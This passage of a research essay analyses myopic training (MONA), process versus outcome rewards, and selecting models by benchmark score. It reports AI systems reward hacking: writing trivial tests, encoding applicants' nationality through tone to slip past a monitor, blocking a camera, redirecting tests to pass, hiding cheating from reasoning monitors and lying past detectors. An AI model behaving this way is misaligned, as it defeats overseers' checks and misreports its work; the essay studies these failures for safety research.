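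$$\max_h \, J(\pi_h) = \max_\pi \, J(\pi)$$

and the best recipe yields a policy as good as the one outcome training seeks. If no recipe has such a reward, the developer gets the best policy that the available rewards can produce, and the left side may be smaller than the right.

The condition is less demanding than it looks. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate anyone's chance of success, because a myopic agent responds only to which action gets the highest reward. A reward of 1 for the best action in each situation and 0 for everything else would work as well as $Q^\star$. In the example with the tests, the family has only two members, and $J$ is 0.6 for one and 0.8 for the other. The developer can end up with the one that scores better even if neither is close to $Q^\star$.

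The derivation does not depend on the length of the training episodes. The equality would still hold if each episode were a single action, with $\gamma = 0$, because the long-run information comes in through the choice of $r_h$.

### Can results teach a developer what to reward?

The derivation takes for granted that results on whole tasks carry enough information to find good step rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove something close to this. They compare two kinds of record of an agent's attempts: one lists the true reward earned at each step, and the other gives only the total. Their method recovers step rewards from the totals by choosing the reward function whose sum over each attempt comes closest to the recorded total $R$:

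$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{attempts}} \Big( \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t) - R \Big)^2$$

If attempts that include a certain step keep scoring higher than otherwise similar attempts without it, the fit gives that step a higher reward. For attempts of $H$ steps, the error in predicting how well a new policy would do is, up to a constant, at most

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

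where $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy is likelier than the old one to reach some situation and take some action there. Four times as many attempts halve the bound. Before this result, the natural worry was that $C$ would have to compare whole attempts, and that number can grow exponentially with their length.

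This supports the view only in part. Jia and colleagues prove it for a fixed set of recorded attempts, and by process supervision they mean the true contribution of each step, not an evaluator's impression of it. They also point out that when each situation contains the complete text so far, as it usually does in word-by-word analyses of language models, covering every situation amounts to covering every attempt. This removes much of the advantage. Their result still supports the claim that knowing only the totals is not, in principle, a great handicap.

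Developers often reward an intermediate step by letting the model finish the task many times from that point and using its success rate as the reward. Jia and colleagues also prove that an agent that maximizes the sum of these rewards over an attempt can end up with a policy at least a third of a point worse than the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an invented three-step task, for example, one opening move earns 1 at once and nothing afterwards, while another earns 0.6 at the very end. The long-run values of the steps add up to 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 for the first route and 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 for the second, so the agent takes the second route even though it earns less.

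A myopic agent wouldn't make that mistake. It compares 1 with 0.6 at the opening move and takes the 1. Long-run value is the right reward for an agent that considers only the current step, even though it is faulty for one that adds rewards up. So myopic optimization does not by itself guarantee that long-run consequences stay out of training.

The developer doesn't need to find $Q^\star$ in one go, either. Jia and colleagues show that an agent maximizing the sum over an attempt can safely use the advantages of any existing policy, meaning how much better each action is than that policy's average in the same situation. A myopic agent given the same advantages would improve on the existing policy but might not reach the best one. The developer could then measure the new model's advantages and train again. Textbooks call this policy iteration, and in small problems with exact measurements it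 reaches the best policy after enough rounds.

A strict ban on outcome rewards would presumably forbid computing step rewards from results like this, but it is harder to rule out people doing something similar by eye. Huawei's team did roughly what the regression does when it saw that malformed tool calls clustered in failed attempts and began to reward valid formatting.

### An outer loop around a myopic learner

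The nearest thing to an experimental test is in Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They studied algorithms that change the conditions they will later face, as a news recommender does if it can make its readers more predictable. They call an incentive hidden from a learner if the learner would not pick up the rewarded behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training. Myopic optimization is one way to hide an incentive whose reward comes later.

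In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting always earns a higher reward in the current round, but cooperating raises the reward available in the next round. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent should learn to defect, and it passes if it does.

The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains several learners in parallel and compares them at intervals. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly adjusts every learner's hyperparameters. Each learner still updates on immediate reward alone. But a learner that happens to cooperate keeps getting rounds with higher rewards, so it does well in the comparison and gets copied. Krueger and colleagues report that ordinary learning algorithms passed their tests, and that adding the outer loop could lead to high levels of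 failure with no change to the rewards. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with the outer loop caused earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests.

This is a small-scale version of the outer-loop argument. The big difference is that population-based training copies weights as well as settings, and makes many selections within one training run. Krueger and colleagues note that this gives the outer loop more control than methods that only tune hyperparameters. A developer who starts each run afresh has less control. Developers come closer to population-based training when they choose among sets of weights, as the Qwen team did when it kept the checkpoint from update 800, but that was one choice late in a project rather than hundreds of automatic ones.

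They tried to remedy this by rotating learners through different copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier behaviour. This worked in the simple tests but did not work well in the simulated news service. It would be hard to apply to a benchmark, because each task would have to pass from model to model every few steps, and the result would no longer measure whether any one model can finish a long job.

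### Where an evaluator's judgement comes from

A process reward requires someone who already knows which steps are good. Critics of myopic training argued in 2020 that this requirement is hard to meet. When an agent sends an email in ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can give no reward at first and wait for the reply to show whether the email was good. A myopic overseer has to judge the email before anyone has replied. In Go, a few lines of code can check who won, but scoring each move requires understanding its advantages better than the program does. The critics thought that having to score each move would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

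They also argued that the safety gain is smaller than it seems. Let $M(s,a)$ be any approval score an overseer might give. Then $M$ is the optimal long-run value function for an ordinary reward, namely

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. To check, add the discounted value of the best next action, $\gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$, and the second term cancels, leaving $M(s,a)$. So for every myopic set-up there is a non-myopic one that favours the same behaviour. If an agent trained on $R$ would benefit from planning ahead, so would an agent trained on $M$, because planning ahead helps it work out which actions the overseer will score highly.

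Defenders of myopic training had good answers to some of this. The equivalence holds for any scores, including random ones, and nobody thinks random scores would teach an agent to gather power, so the existence of a matching reward is weak evidence of danger. They also argued that small errors in approval do less harm than small errors in a reward. An agent rewarded for berries might take over the world to get more of them, but an overseer who saw the agent start to do this would disapprove. The critics granted that the equivalence fails if the agent can interfere with its own training. An overseer with enough help, for instance from other AI systems, might also understand more than the agent it is training.

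The two sides ended up disagreeing about whether people can judge actions without predicting their consequences. Critics said that an overseer good enough to train a competitive agent would in effect be evaluating consequences. Defenders replied that people mostly judge by habit and rules of thumb, and forecast only when something is new to them.

The development loop can improve those rules of thumb when overseers lack the experience to judge them. (This extends the 2020 argument, which was about overseers, not recipes.) An experienced programmer approves of reproducing a fault before changing the code because, over her career, people who did that fixed more faults, so her approval is based on past outcomes. When nobody has that experience, as with a 300-step job in unfamiliar software, the developer can still find out which instructions work by trying several and comparing benchmark scores.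 The less an overseer can foresee, the more of the knowledge in the process reward will have come from the development loop.

The critics suggested a compromise in which the overseer watches a whole attempt before scoring each action in it. Rewards from later steps are not passed back to earlier ones, so the update is still myopic in form, but the scores depend on what actually happened. The critics warned that this gives an agent more opportunity to manipulate the overseer. A development loop is like a slow, coarse version of this compromise, because the developer watches whole attempts from one run and changes how the evaluator scores steps in the next.

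### A rich enough family and a good enough search

The derivation gives full equivalence with outcome training only if some available recipe rewards a best action in every situation the agent meets. Twelve recipes can produce at most twelve policies, while a task with 20 points where the agent chooses between two actions has about a million routes through it. Plain-language instructions make the family of recipes far larger, because a developer can write "prefer brief tests, except for code that handles payments" and keep adding exceptions indefinitely. But the evaluator still has to recognise when an exception applies. Professional Go players thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a blunder, and it's hard to think of a general instruction that would have made them score it highly without also making them approve of many real blunders.

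The developer then has to find the right recipe in the family. Each trial requires a training run, which took about 61,000 GPU-hours for the last stage of Qwen-CUA, so the developer can't try every recipe as the notation $\arg\max_h$ implies. A benchmark score gives only a few bits of information about what to change, and it is noisy. On 100 tasks, a developer will almost never confuse a model with a true success rate of 60% with one at 80%. With true rates of 78% and 80%, the worse model will come out ahead in roughly a third of comparisons, so a long search made of such small steps will often move to a worse model. Reading the failed attempts helps much more than the score because it suggests which step to reward next, but only when the reader can see how that step affected the result.

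## The view that choosing among recipes differs in kind from training on outcomes

A search this slow and noisy could still be a weak form of outcome optimization. Some researchers make the stronger claim that choosing among finished models has different effects from reinforcing a model's actions, even when both rely on the same score, because a developer who chooses can only pick from the models the recipes happen to produce.

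### Rejecting a model and training it to pass

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that choosing among recipes differs in kind from training on outcomes. The argument used a worked example about a test for misaligned models, meaning models with goals their developers would reject. The 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* repeats the example in a discussion of which safety tests developers should train on.

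A developer has a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model and 90% a misaligned one. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But the test is easy to get around, because for every misaligned model that fails, slightly different weights would give a model that is just as misaligned and passes.

One strategy is to keep the test out of training. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and runs the test. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and tries another idea, until a model passes. Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. The other 900 would be misaligned, and 90 of those would pass too. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

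$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

Only 18% of models pass, so the developer should expect to train five or six.

The alternative is to penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. Training then changes the weights to lower the penalty, and the shortest path for a misaligned model may lead to a similar model that is still misaligned but passes. If every misaligned model ends up passing, a pass is no evidence of alignment, and the chance that the model is aligned stays at 10%. MacDermott thinks this is likely but doesn't claim to have proved it, because the result depends on the path that training takes.

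Experiments partly support him. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, OpenAI researchers penalised a coding model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in that reasoning. FAR, an AI safety research group, trained models against lie detectors. With weak detectors, the models lied undetected more than 85% of the time. With detectors that caught more than about 80% of lies, or with certain changes to the training method, the models lied less than 25% of the time. So the 10% in MacDermott's example applies when a test is easy to get around, and a better test may still work after models are trained against it.

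### From a misalignment test to a benchmark

MacDermott's developer is looking for a good property that few models have. With a benchmark of long tasks, the worry is about a bad property that few models have, such as a habit of changing settings early in a job so that a later check will pass. Suppose 5% of recipes produce a model with this habit. Suppose also that 90% of those models reach the score the developer wants, compared with 30% of the rest. Among the models that reach it, the share with the habit is

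$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.95} \approx 0.14$$

Choosing by score has nearly tripled the share. Rejection preserves the correlation between passing a test and whatever goes with it, including both exploits and competence.

But the effect of choosing is limited by the number of models trained. If a developer trains *n* models without looking at any results and then picks one, the chance that the chosen model has a given habit is at most *n* times the chance for a single model. With twelve models and a habit that one model in a thousand would have, that is at most 1.2%, however strongly the benchmark favours the habit. Outcome training has no such limit, because over many updates it can turn a model that almost never does something into one that usually does. I think this is the best form of the argument, since it doesn't depend on the benchmark being a good one.

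The limit holds only if the developer writes all the recipes before seeing any results. MacDermott acknowledges that in practice developers use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, and that they usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. He still thinks much of this work amounts to trying things until something scores well, and that it is closer to random search than to gradient descent. He adds that overfitting to validation results is possible but is a much smaller problem in practice.

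Some recipe searches, however, are gradient descent. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, a 2025 paper, describes how to choose training data by computing metagradients, which measure how a finished model's score would change if each training example counted slightly more or less. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, developed the method for larger models. They give every example a weight, start all the weights at 1, train the model and then update the weights:

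$$w \leftarrow \big[\, w - \eta \, \nabla_w L'(\mathcal{A}(w)) \,\big]_+$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(w)$ is the model trained with weights $w$, $L'$ is its error on a small set of target examples, $\eta$ is the step size, and the brackets set negative weights to zero. To save computing power, the researchers also update the weights partway through a training run. They tested the method on models that predict which of two answers people prefer. The training data was 155,577 comparisons, and the target was a smaller set about science, mathematics and coding. On unseen comparisons from the target domain, the error was 15% lower than with equal weights.

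This is far from tuning an agent, because the method needs a target score that changes smoothly with the model's weights, and a count of solved tasks doesn't. But the method shows that a developer can leave the target score out of the model's training objective and still follow the score's gradient by choosing the training data. MacDermott's calculation assumes that recipes are drawn at random, so it doesn't apply to this kind of search.

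### When few ideas work, or all fail together

Rejection also helps less when good models are rare and tests are poor. MacDermott himself raises a case where only 1% of training ideas give an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass the tests as misaligned ones. Passing then raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or from a 1% chance to about 2%.

Commenters raised the more damaging problem that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, because the same community comes up with them and they rely on similar data and methods. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of a developer's ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. If the test's errors are independent from one model to the next, a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%,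 because the failure was evidence that none of the ideas work. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps going until a model passes ends up with an aligned model 10% of the time, which is no better than using no test.

Recipes for agents have a lot in common too. A developer's twelve versions may share a starting model, most of their data and the same evaluator. If all twelve produce the same bad habit, choosing among them won't remove it. The similarity also limits the harm that choosing can do, because the resulting models differ so little.

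### Is there a line between training and validation?

A reply to MacDermott disputes the idea that validation is always the safer use of a test. It starts from the same rule, written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

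The rule holds whether or not the developer trains on the test. Training on it can lower the first factor on the right and raise the second. In MacDermott's example the first factor is 9 and the second is 1/9, which gives even odds. Suppose training on the test makes it useless, so the first factor falls to 1, but also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. The odds are then 3 to 2, so the developer does better by training on the test. If the share rose only to 20%, the odds would be 1 to 4, and keeping the test out of training would be better. A large rise could happen if a model's values form early and persist, because training on a test that a capable model could fool might still push a weaker one in the right direction.

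The reply also recommends running a good test on throwaway models to learn which training ideas are bad, then dropping those ideas, rather than retraining until a model happens to pass. This is sensible advice, but it describes a development loop, in which results shape the next recipe. Someone who follows it is no longer making the random draws that MacDermott's calculation of 50% depends on.

Others describe a range of options with no sharp boundary. One researcher ranked a penalty in the training objective as exerting the most pressure, followed by hill-climbing on a detector without training on it, and then by working out why the detector fired before changing the training. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* gives a similar ordering in the phrase "iterating (or even training)" against detectors. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*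 concludes that whether developers used a test in training "isn't merely a binary question", because a test they kept out can share blind spots with one they trained on. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a report on work at Aether Research, gives preliminary evidence that this happens and warns that checking a held-out test repeatedly can turn into hill-climbing on it.

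This weakens the claim that choosing among recipes differs in kind from training on outcomes, at least for developers who revise recipes in response to results. The two methods still differ in how much pressure they exert and in what that pressure can affect.

### Credit for single actions

A benchmark score measures a whole recipe, whereas outcome training adjusts a model based on what it did in particular attempts. The agent described earlier, for example, redirects the tests to a temporary folder at step 4 and saves its faulty export there at step 17. If honest attempts at some task always fail, and one attempt in a group of eight passes by using this trick, every action in that attempt gets an advantage of roughly +2.6. The trick then becomes more likely in later attempts, and it can keep spreading as long as it is rewarded.

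Now suppose the developer trains only on process rewards, and the trick turns up in one attempt in a thousand. A recipe that doubled this rate would raise the benchmark score by about a tenth of a percentage point. On 500 tasks, chance typically moves a score by about two points, so the developer couldn't detect the difference. If the developer chose that recipe, it would be for other reasons, and in the next run the evaluator would still score step 4 by how it looked. The development loop can favour an exploit only once the exploit is common enough to affect the average.

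This is a real advantage of the restriction, but it doesn't follow that selection needs credit for single actions in order to work. Ordinary outcome training often gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, and evolution strategies do without actions altogether. An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a model, lets each copy attempt the task, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored well:

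$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{R}_i \, \epsilon_i$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\epsilon_i$ is the random change made to copy *i*, $\hat{R}_i$ is that copy's score relative to the others, $G$ is the number of copies, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update.

*Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared an evolution strategy with reinforcement learning on Sudoku puzzles that an agent fills in one cell at a time, with a reward only at the end. The two methods did about equally well on puzzles with 5 or 10 blanks. With 15 blanks, the evolution strategy's success rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than that of the best run of the usual group-based reinforcement learning. The paper's proposed explanation is that every action adds noise to a reinforcement learning update, so under its assumptions the variance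 grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while an evolution strategy makes one random change per attempt, however long the attempt is. The test set had only 32 puzzles for each number of blanks, so the gap amounts to four puzzles, but the result counts against the idea that selection on whole attempts must fail on long tasks.

The comparison with a development loop is loose. The evolution strategy in the Sudoku experiment changed the weights directly and compared 32 copies at every update, while a developer may compare a dozen recipes in a year. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the outer loop was more likely to undo a learner's short-sightedness when it compared more learners and compared them more often. Both results suggest that the number of comparisons and how directly they change the weights both matter.

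Some evidence also suggests that selection on whole attempts finds different strategies. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters and reported that evolution strategies handled long horizons and delayed rewards better than reinforcement learning and were less prone to reward hacking. If that holds for agents, not crediting single actions could make selection safer without making it weak.

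Developers can also assign some of the missing credit themselves. They do this when they trace failed attempts to a kind of mistake and change the recipe, and they could do the same for successes. But to pass on the trick with the temporary folder, someone would have to notice that it helped and then write a recipe that encouraged it, and most people who noticed it would recognise it as cheating.

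### Reasons that come before results

A weight update comes with no explanation, whereas a developer can usually say why a recipe should change. Huawei's team added tasks with dependent steps because its agent had failed to carry information from one tool to the next. A colleague could have judged that reason before anyone trained a model. A company could even adopt a rule rejecting any change that nobody can justify in advance, regardless of its effect on the score. The rule would work like an approval reward for the developers.

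*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours a similar approach to misbehaviour. Developers would describe what went wrong in general terms, derive a principle and train the model to reason with it, rather than penalise the model each time a monitor catches it. The essay suggests that this is less likely to teach a model to hide the behaviour, because the fix also covers versions the monitor would miss.

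A convincing reason may, however, be a poor predictor of what will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers to predict, for each of 45 pairs of ideas from papers on language processing, which idea did better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers with a background in the topic judged each pair and wrote down their rationales. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. Yet individual researchers agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, so they found similar ideas convincing. Even the best performer on each topic, chosen with hindsight, was right only 60% of the time.

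The sample is small, the pairs were hard, and the researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction. Developers who know their own model and have read its failures may do better. But if they predict about as poorly, they would be using their reasons to pick which changes to try, then keeping the ones that improved benchmark results. After many rounds, they would have a good reason for every change they kept, even though the selection had depended mostly on the benchmark.

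Wen and colleagues also found that a language model could learn to make these predictions from past results. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs of ideas labelled only with the winner, picked the better idea in 77% of new cases. When they trained it to write out its reasoning first, accuracy was about 48%, possibly because its reasoning was poor to begin with. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to smaller models, with 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards. A developer could use such a predictor to approve changes before any training run, but the approval would rest on earlier benchmark results and might come without a reason a person could check. Driss and colleagues deliberately do without such reasons. They argue that an example's value should be judged by its effect on the finished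 model "rather than by external heuristics", since human judgements of good data can be unreliable.

A reason can still be useful for safety when it doesn't predict the score. A reviewer may not know whether rewarding clarifying questions will help on a benchmark, but can tell that asking them is acceptable. The reviewer would also reject an instruction to redirect test files, however much it helped. Problems are harder to catch when the reason is respectable. A reviewer would probably have approved the developer's instruction that an evaluator favour brief, readable tests, without foreseeing that brief tests would let bad repairs through.

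## The view that it depends on how far results determine the rewards

An engineer may instruct an evaluator to favour brief tests because she finds them easier to check, or a team may keep that instruction because models trained with it score higher. The rewards are the same either way. But a search guided by results will select instructions that help for reasons nobody has noticed, which an engineer relying on judgement would find only by luck. On the third view, a developer is optimizing for long-task results if those results determine the rewards, but not if the developer sets them by judgement, and many developers fall somewhere in between.

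The best evidence for this view comes from the work on MONA, which compared several sources of approval while keeping optimization myopic.

### Two sources of foresight

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the whole sum $r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$. The later terms give the agent foresight because training strengthens actions that make later rewards more likely, whether or not anyone understands the connection. Myopic optimization credits an action with only the immediate reward, $r_i$.

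An agent trained this way would be little use on long tasks if its rewards covered only immediate results. Farquhar and colleagues therefore put the foresight into the reward:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \big)$$

$r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval reward. The overseer thinks ahead, and the agent learns to take the actions that the overseer expects will help.

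Suppose the evaluator gives the agent 0.2 for redirecting the tests to a temporary folder at step 4, and would give 0.7 for inspecting the faulty loop instead. Suppose also that the redirect eventually earns 1 from the tests, while the honest attempt fails and earns 0. Ignoring discounting and the other steps, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the redirect with 1.2 and the inspection with 0.7, so it strengthens the redirect. MONA compares only the evaluator's scores, 0.2 and 0.7, so it strengthens the inspection. This works even if the evaluator doesn't recognise the cheat, as long as it finds the redirect less useful than a normal next step.

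Both methods use the same step scores here, so scoring steps is not enough to prevent long-horizon optimization if training still adds up the rewards. Lindner told AXRP that "process supervision" now typically means rewarding individual steps while still optimizing for the sum of those rewards.

Approval can come from a hand-written rule, a model trained on human judgements or an AI evaluator. It can also be slow and expensive. For example, an overseer could run a tournament or commission a research project before scoring an action. The only restriction is that approval should not depend on what happened after the agent acted.

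A developer also has to decide how much work counts as one step. In Lindner's example, an overseer judges a research agent's approach after an hour of work, instead of judging its result after a day. He would choose the longest step in which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't recover from.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about incentives using a causal influence diagram. In the diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and separate symbols mark the agent's decision and the rewards it is trained to maximize. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to one of those rewards.

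In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can affect every later situation and, through those situations, every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. In MONA, only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ count towards the action at step $i$, so the agent has an incentive to control those two rewards and the situation they directly depend on, but nothing later. For example, it gains nothing at step 4 from tampering with a test that runs at step 30.

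MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, where one undesired action earns a high reward without help from later steps. An agent can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer. MONA's developers argue that single steps are easier to check because they give an agent fewer ways to mislead an overseer.

The theorem also takes the approval function as given. Farquhar and colleagues separately prove the result that the nested-maximization argument relies on, which is that a myopic agent behaves optimally for the original reward if approval equals the best achievable later reward. If that reward is flawed, the agent may therefore carry out a reward hack one approved step at a time, even though it has no incentive to control later rewards.

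If approval for an action depends on how well an expert would do after it, the agent earns at least as much reward on average as the expert, whereas an agent that imitates the expert can at best do equally well.

Myopic optimization doesn't rule out long reward hacks, however. The first step of a hack may happen to look good to the overseer, and training will then strengthen that step. Farquhar and colleagues accept this but consider finding a hack by accident much less dangerous than optimizing for one.

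### Programs, loans and a camera

The researchers tested MONA in three artificial environments. In the main comparisons, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards, but only the latter counted later rewards towards earlier actions.

In the first environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then a program to pass them. An evaluator, also a language model, scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not asked to consider coverage. The reward for the program was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and another 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained the model ten times with each method, using different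 random seeds.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, and it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Later in training, it consistently wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward during training, but the MONA model did better on high-quality tests that neither model had written.

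A developer comparing the two models by training reward would have chosen the one that cheated, but would have chosen the one trained with MONA if they had used the independent tests. Tuning training toward a benchmark can therefore undo the benefit of myopic training or reinforce it, depending on whether the benchmark has the same flaw as the training reward.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why the evaluator in this experiment would score trivial tests lower than thorough ones if it checks correctness and the trivial tests are correct. Lindner replied that the evaluator probably somewhat favored comprehensive tests despite its instructions, and that the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. He considers this realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests strange. But MONA's success may then have depended on a slight bias in the evaluator. A developer who compared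 evaluators by the training reward of the resulting models could remove that bias without knowing it was there.

In the second environment, the same model decided on synthetic loan applications. It first wrote a summary, with a penalty if a monitor found any reference to the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality matched the correct label in 100% of cases and cash flow matched it in 70%. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so a model using only cash flow could average at most

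$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

Across five seeds, MONA scored roughly 0.4 and ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher, though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either. The researchers then switched only the nationality on each application. This had no effect on the MONA model's reward but greatly reduced that of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which had learned to convey nationality through tone. Given a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, that model described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when she was Welsh, but wrote that she had very little disposable income when she was English.

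The researchers also accidentally ran a version that rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still conveyed nationality through tone, so the penalty can't have taught it to hide nationality. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention it. MONA's clean result may also depend on how strongly the model was trained. Lindner told AXRP that with more optimization of the second step, a MONA model might learn to pick up accidental traces of nationality in its own summaries.

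The third environment is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want it to push in only one box, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both and earn twice the reward.

The researchers used the grid to test horizons between the two methods. An agent can optimize for the next *M* steps of reward and rely on approval for what comes after. With $M = 1$ and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera. As *M* grew, it blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. Longer horizons were safe when blocking the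 camera took more boxes. In practice, a developer won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

MONA training also worked when it started from a policy that always blocked the camera, replacing that habit with the intended behaviour. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the hack.

### When results enter the approval

The most relevant result for the development loop comes from a variation on the loan experiment. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, whose weights no longer changed, instead of asking an evaluator about it. The frozen copy made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. Optimization was still myopic, and the model writing the summaries was not trained on its own later decisions.

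The reward hacking returned despite the short horizon, because approval depended on what happened after the summary. The agent learned to express nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to that tone. The decisions again changed when the nationality was switched.

This result is evidence against the idea that a short training horizon is enough by itself. It's weaker evidence about benchmark tuning, because the frozen model scored individual summaries, while a benchmark scores a whole model.

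Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The example of the agent with the temporary folder shows how they differ.

1. *The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself.* She approves of an action if it would help her. Redirecting the tests would not, since she has no plan to put a faulty export in the folder.
2. *The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.* She doesn't see what the agent does next. She can approve of plans that she couldn't carry out, but only if she can see why a step would help. The programming and loan experiments used approval of this kind.
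3. *The overseer asks a more powerful predictor,* such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Traders who knew about the trick might correctly predict that the tests would pass, without mentioning that the bug would remain.
4. *The overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulation, or for real, and approval depends on her result.* The redirect pays off if she unknowingly completes the trick, for instance by saving the export in the folder. The frozen model in the loan experiment completed the hack in this way.
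5. *The agent finishes the task in a simulation.* It can now carry out both halves of the trick itself, and the redirect earns high approval. The only hacks this excludes are those that rely on something missing from the simulation.
6. *The agent finishes the task for real, and the overseer calculates approval from its rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning would.* Nothing is left of MONA's protection.

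Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases. Moving down the list usually raises the measured reward, so developers under pressure to improve results have a reason to move down. The amount of reward they give up by staying near the top is unknown. Filan proposed testing this with Go by training a program using a good amateur's judgement of positions as approval, then seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner thought such a program might become significantly superhuman, because people can recognise good moves that they wouldn't have found.

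### Knowing that something works without knowing why

In the interview, Lindner described the danger as outcome reward "leaking" into approval. Filan said the problem arises when an overseer can predict that an action will lead to high reward but not that the reward will come from cheating. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve of the action, and one who foresees both the reward and the cheating disapproves. Lindner agreed, but thought this combination unlikely in a person who simply imagines what will happen next, though he accepted that a prediction market could produce it.

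A benchmark can put a developer in the same position. In the example with the brief tests, the developer can see from the scores which instructions win, but not that they win by letting bad repairs through. Developers can therefore learn from benchmark results which rewards work without learning why. Under the third view, this is a more precise reason to worry about those results than the fact that they are outcomes.

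### A reproduction with learned approval

In a small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to measure what happens at different points on the scale, repackaging the code for the camera grid and adding several new sources of approval. It's a preprint by a single independent researcher and hasn't been peer reviewed, unlike the original work by Farquhar and colleagues, published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

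Heath confirmed a large difference between the original methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while MONA with perfect approval hacked it in 0.0% and did the task as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from data DeepMind released, not from a new training run, so they confirm the published result but don't independently replicate it.

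The new part replaces perfect approval with two learned classifiers. One predicts the probability that an action leads to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it leads to hacking. Approval is the first probability minus the second. In the best reported run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety.

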